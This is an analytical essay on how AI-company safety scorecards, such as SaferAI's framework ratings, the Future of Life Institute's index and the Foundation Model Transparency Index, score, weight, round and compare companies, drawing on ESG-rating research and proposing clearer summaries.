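Stelling and colleagues use a finer scale of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, and give firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the study's four areas and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two colleagues then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how often independent scorers would agree, since people who have seen a score tend to stay close to it. SaferAI could estimate that rate by asking a new scorer to rate 100 of the 780 pairs without seeing the existing scores. If the two sets matched on about 90 pairs, the estimated agreement rate would be about 90%, with a margin of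 error of roughly six percentage points.

The Future of Life Institute gives its experts much more freedom, since they choose one letter grade for a whole area and weigh the indicators as they see fit. The institute guides them with a one-line description of each main grade. It also summarises the relevant laws for them, but tells readers that this summary is not an official rubric. Experts may explain their grades but don't have to.

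Because the institute publishes only average grades, a C could mean that every expert chose C, or that one chose A and another chose F. The institute could show how much its experts agreed, without naming them, by publishing the number of graders and the highest and lowest grades in each area.

Safety frameworks allow a direct comparison of two rating methods, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but has its own experts assign the grades. The experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D, while SaferAI gave them 34%, 33% and 16%. The gap probably comes mainly from how the two methods set their standards. SaferAI reserves 100% for the highest possible standard in an industry-derived benchmark that no AI company comes close to meeting, while the experts can decide how much to expect. The two organisations also assessed different versions of some frameworks,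 but this probably matters less. A reader who knew only the B- would think far better of Anthropic's framework than one who knew only the 34%. Both organisations rank Anthropic's framework first, but these rankings aren't fully independent evidence because they rely on the same indicators.

### One policy under three methods

OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy gets very different results under the three methods. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues ask, "Does the developer disclose a whistleblower protection policy?" A company that does can earn one point out of 100, whether its policy is excellent or barely qualifies.

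Stelling and colleagues ask whether a company has a strong speak-up culture, but look only at its safety framework. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise that the company won't retaliate. The study gives OpenAI 25% on this criterion in its text and 10% in its results table. OpenAI's separate policy does prohibit retaliation, and the Future of Life Institute's staff rated the January 2026 version 10 out of 10 on that point.

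Anthropic scored 90% on the same criterion. Its framework from May 2025 promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Its whistleblowing policy was still private at the time. A company with a private policy scored far above one with a public policy because SaferAI was rating promises in a different document.

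The policy was one of many things experts at the institute considered before giving OpenAI a C for governance, and outsiders cannot tell whether it raised or lowered that grade.

Ratings of single items also let readers notice when assessors seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's framework promised a channel for taking complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, to board members, and SaferAI counted this in Anthropic's favour. The institute's staff later scored Anthropic's whistleblowing policy 0 out of 10 on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic may have left the promised channel out of the policy, or the staff may have overlooked it or decided that a channel covering one executive was not enough. Readers can check the policy, which they would not have known to do if they had seen only a B for governance.

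### Presence or quality?

Stelling and colleagues state that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. They explain that a company could score well for setting danger thresholds too high to be useful, or for promising audits by people without enough expertise.

Their scale doesn't fit this description, because scorers have to judge quality. A score of 75% requires an approach that demonstrates "expertise and careful consideration", 90% requires "mastery", and 100% requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking". The upper levels also describe how complete or mature the company's implementation appears, which is hard to tell from a policy document.

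The scores seem to mix factual checks with judgments of quality. Anthropic got 100% for the frequency of its model evaluations because its framework ties them to both fixed time intervals and increases in computing power. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. In these cases the scorers seem to have looked for specific commitments and found them, which supports the team's description of its method. But OpenAI got 90% for describing "with nuance and expertise" several strategies for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which is a judgment of quality. The wording of some criteria also requires such a judgment, for example by asking for "credible plans" or a "strong" risk culture.

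The team's statement is accurate in a narrower sense, because the scorers judged how well a framework describes a process, not how well the process works. Even so, the study concludes that a framework with a low score "likely describes inadequate risk management". A better name for what the scores measure would be "thoroughness of written commitments".

SaferAI already has a checklist for each criterion, so it could base each level on the number of items in a framework. For speak-up culture, the items might be anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, a route to the board and a promise not to silence staff by contract, each worth 25%. Going by the study's descriptions, Anthropic would score 100%, Microsoft 50% and xAI 25%. SaferAI gave them 90%, 75% and 75%. Weighting the items equally is still a judgment, but readers can see and change it, and two scorers would seldom disagree about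 the count.

### What rules and experts each miss

Written rules let someone else repeat a rating and challenge it. The mismatch between OpenAI's 25% and 10% is embarrassing for SaferAI, but readers can find it because SaferAI published its scores in detail. A similar error in a confidential grade would probably stay hidden.

When ratings depend on documents, companies can earn points with paperwork. xAI scored 75% for speak-up culture because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at xAI, and its staff rated the information they had 1.0 out of 10 on average. Raters who look only at documents also miss conduct that contradicts them. The institute's experts could also consider Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, although Meta's whistleblowing arrangements averaged 4.7, not far below OpenAI's 5.4.

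Experts can also question the criteria. One of the institute's reviewers objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. A scorer who has to mark a fixed list of tests as present or absent has nowhere to record that objection.

Because experts have this freedom, outsiders can't retrace how they reached a grade. Companies and critics therefore can't tell which changes would raise a C or which step to dispute if they think it is wrong. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters most and keeping grades consistent.

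An assessor can get most of the benefits of both methods by applying a rubric first and then letting experts adjust the result in writing. In Meta's case, the assessor would record the rubric score for the policy, the number of points an expert deducted, and the reason, with a link to the finding about the agreement. Readers who consider the agreement irrelevant could add the points back. The assessor would also need to limit the size of adjustments, or experts could ignore the rubric altogether.

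### Interests that enter through the criteria

An assessor can score every company honestly and still favour its own interests through its choice of criteria. One of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter the institute organised in October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In describing the indicator, the institute mentions the "broad coalition" that endorsed the letter, but not its own role.

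Companies can therefore earn credit for joining the assessor's campaign. The indicator also fits poorly in an area about openness, since a company could be completely open about its reasons for opposing a ban. Its effect on the grades was probably small, since Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive signed, got a D in this area, while Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders signed.

Another indicator in the same area is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Including it is reasonable because the answers contain information that companies had not published elsewhere, and the institute makes them public. But a company that objects to the assessor could publish the same information on its own website and get no credit on this indicator. The five companies that answered hold the top five places in the overall ranking, though this may be because companies with better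 practices are more willing to answer. Answering also supplies evidence for other indicators, so cooperating with the institute can improve a company's grades in several areas.

SaferAI has a different kind of conflict. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that ranks third of twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues. People who help draft a framework are likely to include what they consider good practice, which their colleagues will then find when they score the framework, even if nobody intends to favour G42. G42 did best in risk governance, with 38%. It got 90% for having a dedicated risk committee of managers, while the next-best company, Meta, got 25%.

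SaferAI discloses its role in footnotes to the list of companies and to the ranking, but doesn't say there which passages it worked on, whether G42 paid for the help or whether the same people scored the framework. These details would be especially useful because the study contains three different scores for G42's internal audit: 10% and 25% in the text and 50% in the table of results. G42's third place still looks fairly secure, because the study's four areas count equally and G42's governance score would have to fall from 38% to below about 26% before Meta overtook it. Even so, having someone outside SaferAI score G42 would be a better safeguard than disclosing SaferAI's role in a footnote.

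Wan and colleagues provide a fuller disclosure, which covers both the conflict of interest and how the team handled it. They state in a first-page note that one author started a job at Google, which the index scores, in October 2025. They add that the team had finalised all scores before then, that this author did no further work on the project, and that a co-author independently reviewed his contributions. The study's timeline combines final scoring and writing the paper in one stage from September to December, so the exact date of the final scores would make it easier to check that they came before he started the job.

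Strong views can influence ratings as much as money can. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. According to its biographies, one of them leads Encode, a youth group that advocates AI regulation. The information-sharing area includes companies' positions on such regulation. Excluding everyone with a view on regulation would leave few qualified experts, but the institute could list which areas each expert graded so that readers can take the experts' views into account.

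A disclosure is most useful next to the rating it concerns. It should describe the relationship, any payment and who did the scoring, and give the company's result without the affected item. For the superintelligence statement, the institute could write: "We organised this statement and want companies to sign it. Readers who do not share that aim can leave this indicator out." Readers could leave it out only if the experts rated the indicator separately, which the experts don't do now.

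## Combining ratings into one score and comparing years

Many readers of a scorecard only ever see the total. To calculate it, an assessor usually multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is the rating on one indicator or area, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Assessors always choose weights, even when they take a plain average, which gives every item the same weight. The Future of Life Institute averages six areas, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

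Two assessors can give the same company different total scores because they differ in what they count (scope), how they rate it (measurement) or how much each rating contributes to the total (weight). In this invented example, both rate a company out of 100.

| Item | Assessor A: rating | Assessor A: weight | Assessor B: rating | Assessor B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 60 | 50% | 40 | 60% |
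| Whistleblowing policy | 80 | 50% | 80 | 20% |
| Lobbying | Not counted | 0% | 20 | 20% |
| Total | 70 | | 44 | |

One way to explain the 26-point gap is to change A's method into B's one step at a time. Using B's lower rating for testing reduces A's total from 70 to 60. Giving testing three times the weight of whistleblowing, as B does, reduces it to 50, and adding lobbying reduces it to 44. In this order, measurement accounts for 10 points, weight for 10 and scope for 6. The split depends on the order of the steps. If the weights change first, weight accounts for only 5 points and measurement for 15.

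Averaging also lets a good rating make up for a bad one. A company with 90 for testing and 10 for security has the same average as a company with 50 for both, although poor security might make the first one more dangerous. An assessor can instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratings and takes the square root. The second company then still scores 50, but the first drops to 30. The United Nations made this change to its Human Development Index in 2010. An assessor can also cap the overall grade, for example at a C for any company with an F in any area. This cap would not have changed any overall grade in the institute's 2026 index, because all six companies with an F in some area already scored below a C.

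### Where one letter ends and the next begins

The Future of Life Institute converts each letter grade to a number, from 4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A, and 3.7 for A- down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. A company's average usually falls between two letters, and the institute doesn't state which one the company gets. The published grades are all consistent with rounding down, where a company gets a letter only if its average reaches that letter's value. The table compares the published grades with the nearest letters and adds the scores from the institute's Winter 2025 edition.

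| Company | Winter 2025 score | 2026 score | Printed letter, 2026 | Nearest letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
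| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine grades. The leader would have a B-, and there would be one F instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but some of the institute's conclusions depend on which one it uses. It cites the three F's, which went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, as a sign that inadequate safety is a global problem. It also treats the lack of any grade above a C+ as a sign that even the best companies are far from adequate, though Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points.

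OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, which the institute marks with a downward arrow. Its score fell by 0.03 points, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to 0.02 below it. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but its grade stayed the same. A single reviewer could have kept OpenAI at a C+. If three reviewers graded an area and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+, the area average would have risen by 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.02. The institute itself seems to have had trouble with this grade, since its table of results gives OpenAI a C but the paragraph above the table gives "C+, 2.28".

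The institute apparently rounds down the area grades too. Anthropic's letter grades in the six areas average 2.55 when converted to numbers, but its published total is 2.66. The total is higher than the average of the letters for all nine companies, and for all eight in the previous edition. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some totals would almost certainly be lower than that average.

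The institute doesn't publish the numbers behind the area letters, so readers can't reproduce the totals. Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, even though the two companies have the same letter in every area except governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's lead must come from fractions of a grade that the letters don't show. Publishing the area scores to two decimal places would let readers reproduce the totals.

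### Leaving out existential safety

A reader might reject one of the six areas, most likely existential safety, because it concerns risks from future systems that some people consider too speculative to grade. Removing an area means setting its weight to zero and averaging the other five scores. The institute publishes only letter grades for the areas, so the result is a range. Anthropic's six area scores add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety stands for a score between 1.3 and just under 1.7, so its average in the other five areas is between 2.85 and 2.93.

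| Company | Published score | Without existential safety | Letter, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | D- or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90–1.04 | D- or D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | F |
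| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI would each move up a letter grade. The ranking would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. A reader who doesn't care about existential safety can therefore rely on most of the institute's ranking but not on its letter grades. The institute could let readers set the weights on its website and see the new totals.

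### Why ESG raters disagree

Investors have dealt with conflicting scorecards for decades. Several agencies sell ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies agree perfectly about how companies compare and 0 means no relationship. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. A company in one agency's top 10% for ESG could be rated below average by another.

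To find out why, Berg and his co-authors collected all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. Then they estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings from its category scores. The estimated formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in an agency's ratings.

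With all the ratings in the same form, the team could split the disagreement between any two agencies into scope, measurement and weight. Scope is the part due to categories that only one agency covers. To isolate measurement, the team applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the categories they share, and it counted the remaining disagreement as weight. Averaged over all 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

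The low figure for weight is surprising because the agencies' priorities differ greatly. The three most important categories at KLD, the agency academics have used most, were climate risk, product safety and pay. At Moody's ESG they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. But weights make little difference when the same companies do well in most categories, which is also why dropping existential safety hardly changes the AI ranking.

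Agencies' measurements differed even on simple facts. Two agencies recorded whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive, which anyone can look up, but their scores correlated at only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies, the correlation was 0.92. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that one rated highly tended to score poorly with the other.

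### The rater effect

Some of the measurement differences followed a pattern. An agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others too, more than the company's scores at other agencies would suggest. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, a form of the halo effect. They found that the company and the category alone explained 47% of the variation in category scores, and that taking into account which agency had rated the company raised this to 62%. The agency's general view of a company therefore explained about 15% of the variation.

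The paper suggests two causes. Agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so one person's overall impression of a company affects all its scores. The second cause doesn't require bias. Some agencies refuse a good score to companies that leave a question on the agency's questionnaire unanswered, and a company that skips one question will probably skip others.

Both causes could affect AI scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers know which company they are grading, and they give one grade for a whole area. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas. It may have better practices, but a favourable general impression would produce the same pattern. An assessor could reduce the influence of general impressions by having each scorer rate one indicator for all companies, instead of all indicators for one company. Hiding company names would also help, although experts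 would recognise many of the policies.

### Objections to the ESG research

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Berg and colleagues call this a difference in measurement because both agencies are trying to assess the same thing, but one could also say that they are counting different things. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if only identical indicators counted as shared, all the disagreement would be due to scope. When they used 26 broader categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. With an alternative statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. The finding that weight plays a minor role is the safest of the three because it held in every version.

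The method also leaves out differences in how strict the agencies are. Before comparing the agencies, Berg and his co-authors rescaled each one's ratings to have the same average and spread. An agency that gave every company a low mark would look the same as one that gave every company a high mark, as long as they ranked the companies alike. This suits investors choosing between companies, but it removes information that a reader would need to judge whether any AI company is safe enough.

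In "Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?" (2022), Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their ESG performance. The result held when they compared a company with itself over time, and when they looked at countries that had made disclosure mandatory. A likely explanation is that raters who know nothing about a company tend to make similar assumptions, while raters with a long report can each emphasise different parts of it. Raters also disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions or injuries, than about whether a company had a policy.

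When several assessors give zero to a company that discloses nothing, they agree on how to score nondisclosure, but they may all be wrong about the company. Their agreement is therefore not a reason for companies to disclose less. Companies that disclose a lot may also differ from others in ways that make them harder to rate, though the evidence from mandatory disclosure makes this less likely to be the full explanation. For AI, the finding implies that scorecards could diverge more as new laws require companies to publish more, even if every assessor is competent.

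Researchers also disagree about whether conflicting ratings are a problem to eliminate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because a standard would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, treated each rating as a noisy measurement and used other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise. After the correction, the estimated link between ESG performance and stock returns typically about doubled, which suggests that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement. This approach needs many companies and raters whose errors are largely independent. AI scorecards cover about a dozen companies and reuse one another's evidence, so it would probably not work for them yet.

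### What the EU makes ESG raters disclose

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2, 2026, requires agencies that offer ESG ratings in the EU to publish their methods, their data sources and the limits of both, but it does not standardise the ratings. Agencies must state whether a rating concerns the financial risks a company faces, the company's effect on the world, or both. They can combine environmental, social and governance ratings into one number if they disclose the weight of each. Regulators may not interfere with the content of a rating or the method behind it.

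These rules make scope and weight much easier to see. Measurement is harder to cover because a general description of a method doesn't show how an analyst rated a particular company. If the breakdown in *Aggregate Confusion* is roughly right, publishing the three main weights explains the smallest part of the disagreement.

The regulation is meant for investor ratings, but it also works as a checklist for AI scorecards. The Future of Life Institute would do well on sources and limitations, and it states that its grades measure companies against absolute standards, not against one another. It would do worse on weights, because it sets none within an area. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for every score, which is more than the EU asks of ESG agencies and addresses measurement directly.

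### Meta and Google DeepMind on three scorecards

Whether Meta ranks above Google DeepMind depends on the scorecard. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while AI Lab Watch put it 15 points behind.

Nobody can break this disagreement down as precisely as the one in the ESG study, because the two projects don't share a list of categories. The obvious explanation is a difference in scope, since AI Lab Watch looked beyond published frameworks. The one-point gap in SaferAI's study is also too small to mean much. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, raising Google DeepMind's rating from 25% to 50% on three of them would add about 1.2 points to its total and put it ahead.

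The Future of Life Institute's index allows a better test of scope because one of its six areas uses SaferAI's indicators. Google DeepMind's total is 0.69 points higher than Meta's, so its leads in the six areas add up to 6 × 0.69 = 4.14. For safety frameworks, Google DeepMind has a C (2.0 to just under 2.3) and Meta a C- (1.7 to just under 2.0). Google DeepMind's lead in that area is therefore less than 0.6 points, so at least 85% of its total advantage comes from areas that SaferAI didn't score.

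The institute's reviewers still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead on frameworks, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead using the same indicators. Scope can't explain this difference. The reviewers may have interpreted the evidence or weighted the indicators differently, and the two organisations assessed different versions of some frameworks. A writer comparing the two companies could say, consistently with all three scorecards, that their published frameworks are about equally thorough and that Google DeepMind does better on the wider set of practices the institute examined.

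### Comparing two editions of the same index

A company's score can change because the company behaved differently or because the assessor did. Between the two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, scores fell for seven of the eight companies rated in both and rose for Meta. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, while two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The institute describes both the indicators and the panel as largely unchanged. That is fair, but small changes are enough to move a company's score by 0.03 points.

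The survey is another possible cause. xAI answered it for the 2025 edition but not for the 2026 one, and its score fell by 0.52 points. Meta did the reverse and gained 0.22. But DeepSeek answered neither survey and lost 0.55, so a drop of that size can occur without a change in participation. The institute could at least show how much the new panel mattered, without revealing individual grades, by publishing the average change among the six reviewers who served both times.

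A stable total can also hide a lot of change. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, but its letter grade changed in all six areas, rising in four and falling in risk assessment and information sharing. Its safety frameworks grade rose even though the reviewers criticised it for weakening its pause pledge, and the letter grades don't show what outweighed that criticism.

Ranks can be even more misleading. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and that xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. In the earlier edition, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so Meta needed very little improvement to pass the companies in fourth and fifth. xAI's score fell by half a point, which is much larger than that gap and would be worth reporting without the ranks.

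### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much changing the indicators can matter when comparing years. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier progress on transparency "has deteriorated". But of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, in some cases to make them stricter, and only 9 were unchanged. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 were also absent in 2025, and four others were added. Stanford CRFM gives the new companies' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney.

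The effect of the changing line-up is easy to remove. The 13 scores in 2025 add up to 529. Without the newcomers' 86 points, the other nine companies have 443, an average of 49.2. Their 2024 average was about 55. (The sources read together give exact 2024 scores for eight of the nine and show that AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 points, so the average was between 54.4 and 55.3.)

| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
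|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine companies in both editions, 2024 | About 55 | About −3, because five companies left |
| The same nine companies, 2025 | 49.2 | About −6, for the same companies |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5, because four companies joined |

About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from comparing different companies. The remaining fall of 5 or 6 points averages very different results. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10. Writer gained 16 and IBM gained 31. It is accurate to say that most companies scored lower, since seven of the nine did, but not that companies became 17 points less transparent.

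Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in some places and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 fit the published average, so those are the scores to use when repeating this calculation.

Even the fall of 5 or 6 points reflects changes in measurement as well as conduct. The nine companies faced stricter indicators in 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025. Companies that write their own reports can include information that isn't public elsewhere, so this change alone could have lowered the two scores. Measurement also changed during the earlier rise from 37 to 58. The indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 companies submitted reports for the first time, and on average they released new information on 16.6 indicators. The information was real, but it probably wouldn't have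 appeared if the researchers had kept their old method.

### Real withdrawals of information

Companies did disclose less in some respects, and Wan and colleagues document this well. Later in their paper, they compare the nine companies that appear in both editions on the nine indicators that did not change, which they call their most controlled comparison. They describe how the disclosures changed but give no score for this smaller set, so there is no like-for-like figure to compare with the 17 points. Their examples of companies disclosing less include the following.

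| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing disclosed | Information no longer given |
| OpenAI, provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing disclosed | Information no longer given |
| Meta, training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on H100 chips | Type of chip given, but not the number |
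| Mistral, access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) | Published for Mistral 7B | Not published for Medium 3 | A different model with a different release policy |

In the first two rows, which are the clearest, the companies disclosed less about a newer model than they had about an older one, but they didn't retract anything. Meta's row is less clear because the chip hours are also useful information, and some readers might prefer them. For Mistral, the index compares a small open model with a larger closed one that the company had since made its flagship. That is a change in what Mistral offers, but it is mainly a business decision about releasing models, and anyone who had downloaded Mistral 7B could still use it.

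The researchers also found changes in how companies explain why they don't disclose information. In its 2025 report, Anthropic states on 27 indicators that the information is proprietary. Google acknowledges on 30 that it doesn't disclose the information, and sometimes gives specific reasons, such as the risk that outsiders could work out its methods. These responses don't earn points by themselves, but readers learn from them that the company considered the question and declined to answer.

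The drop in participation is another sign of withdrawal, and it doesn't depend on the indicators. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 (14 of 19) agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). The percentages overstate the change a little because it contacted more companies in 2025, but the number that took part still halved.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

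An index sometimes has to change its indicators because older ones may not cover newer models. Some also prove too easy to satisfy, and keeping them just to compare years would give developers credit for statements that help nobody.

Statistics offices face the same problem when they measure inflation. The basket of goods has to change as people stop buying some products and start buying others. The offices price both the old and the new basket in an overlapping period and use the overlap to connect the two series. An AI scorecard can do this by scoring companies on both the old and the new indicators in the year of the change.

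The researchers did not score the nine companies on the old indicators in 2025, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 55 to 49 came from the companies' disclosures and how much from the new indicators. If the average on the old indicators had been 52, the fall from 55 to 52 would reflect the companies' disclosures, and the remaining fall to 49 would come from the new indicators. If it had been 57, the companies would have become more transparent by the old standard while their published scores fell.

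Double scoring the nine companies would have required 900 ratings on top of the 1,300 that the team made, and the companies answered the new questions in their 2025 reports, not the old ones. A quicker version would use only the nine unchanged indicators, which the team has already scored for all nine companies in both years. That gives 81 pairs of old and new ratings, and publishing how many went up, down or stayed the same would take very little work. Nine indicators are too few to represent transparency as a whole, and the team may have kept them because they were unusually clear. The result would still be a finding about the companies, unaffected by changes to the indicators.

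## Writing the summary, headline and recommendations

Few readers read the evidence behind a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index runs to about 120 pages, but most people who hear of it will see only the two-page summary or a news story. The summary therefore has to show in a few sentences which statements are facts, which are judgments, and who made the judgments.

### The order of a summary

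Each main point can follow the same order: the finding, the criterion, the judgment and who is making it, and the recommendation. On whistleblowing, for example, the institute could write, "Seven of the nine companies have not published a whistleblowing policy. We think outsiders should be able to read these policies, so in our judgment the seven fall short. We recommend that they publish them." A reader who thinks such policies can stay private will reject the criterion, judgment and recommendation, but will still have learned how many companies publish a policy.

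The reason for putting findings before verdicts is practical, since a writer who starts with the finding will notice when there isn't one, which is easy to overlook when the verdict comes first. The experiments on labels and grades didn't vary the order of facts and verdicts, so they don't show that this order works better than the reverse.

Busy readers want the verdict at the top, and a headline can provide it if it says who made the judgment and about whom. "Reviewers give no AI company more than a C+ for safety practices" is a newsworthy factual statement about the reviewers. Hardin's (2025) press release for the institute, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, led with a change in rank instead, so readers can't tell from the headline whether Google DeepMind got worse or OpenAI got better.

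### Three passages rewritten

In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, "despite calling publicly for a pause". It adds that reviewers think this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". With the layers apart, the passage might read:

> Anthropic used to promise to pause development on its own if its models approached certain danger thresholds. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer reports that OpenAI has made its requirements adjustable in a similar way, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped or weakened their pledges to pause. We think companies should pause at these thresholds whatever their competitors do, and by that standard all four have moved backwards. One reviewer believes Anthropic's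 change has weakened safety frameworks in general. We recommend that all four restore an unconditional pledge to pause.

The new version shows what changed at Anthropic and how much of the rest depends on one reviewer's account. Ideally, the institute would replace that account with the old and new wording of each pledge. Writing the last sentence also exposes a gap in the original's company recommendations. The institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes, and its advice to OpenAI and Meta doesn't mention pausing.

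The rewrite leaves out the claim that the companies are calling for a pause. In the full report's introduction, the institute attributes such statements to Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind, but not to Meta. It also explains that they would pause only if companies in several countries agreed to stop together. The rewrite is nearly twice as long, though, and less forceful. The original conveys at a glance that the leading companies are all moving in the same direction, which is important if true.

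The second passage concerns existential safety. The institute calls this the weakest area, lists one constructive effort by each of the four companies, and reports that panelists judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". A layered version could be:

> Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Reviewers considered whether each company has a credible plan for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, monitors the models it uses internally, and does or supports research on the problem. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". We recommend that Anthropic put as much effort into preventing dangerous behaviour as into detecting it.

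The revised summary gives readers the grades, the standard and a correctly attributed quotation. It omits the companies' constructive efforts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models. The original is fairer to the companies because it includes these efforts, and a longer summary should restore them.

The third passage is a single sentence under the heading "European dissonance". The institute writes that the EU leads in AI safety regulation, but "the top European AI company Mistral scored dead last on safety". It could instead write:

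> Mistral received the lowest score of the nine companies, 0.33 out of 4.3. It has not published a safety framework and did not answer our survey. We graded companies largely on public information, so a low score can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as poor practice. In our judgment, Mistral's leaders downplay the risks of advanced AI. We recommend that the company publish a full safety framework and describe its governance.

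This version shows how little information the institute had about Mistral. It drops the original's most interesting idea, the contrast with European regulation, because one company's score can't show whether that regulation is working. Mistral is the only European company in the index, and the institute's selection rules require at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

### Checking the summary against the table

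Writers often draft a summary while the grades are still changing, so mistakes are common. Someone other than the author can catch them by marking every number, superlative and quotation and looking each one up in the results. The table shows this check for six statements in the institute's full report.

| Statement in the text | What the results show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No company exceeds a C- on existential safety | The best grade is a D+ | True but misleading |
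| Most companies score D or below in that area | Seven of nine do | Correct |
| Existential safety is the weakest area | Converted to numbers, its letters average 0.4. The next lowest area, governance, averages about 1.0 | Correct |
| OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ | The table gives a C | Contradiction |
| Anthropic leads five of the six areas | It has the best letter in four areas and shares the best letter in two | Readers can't check this from the letters |
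| The index covers "eight companies" | Nine names follow | Error |

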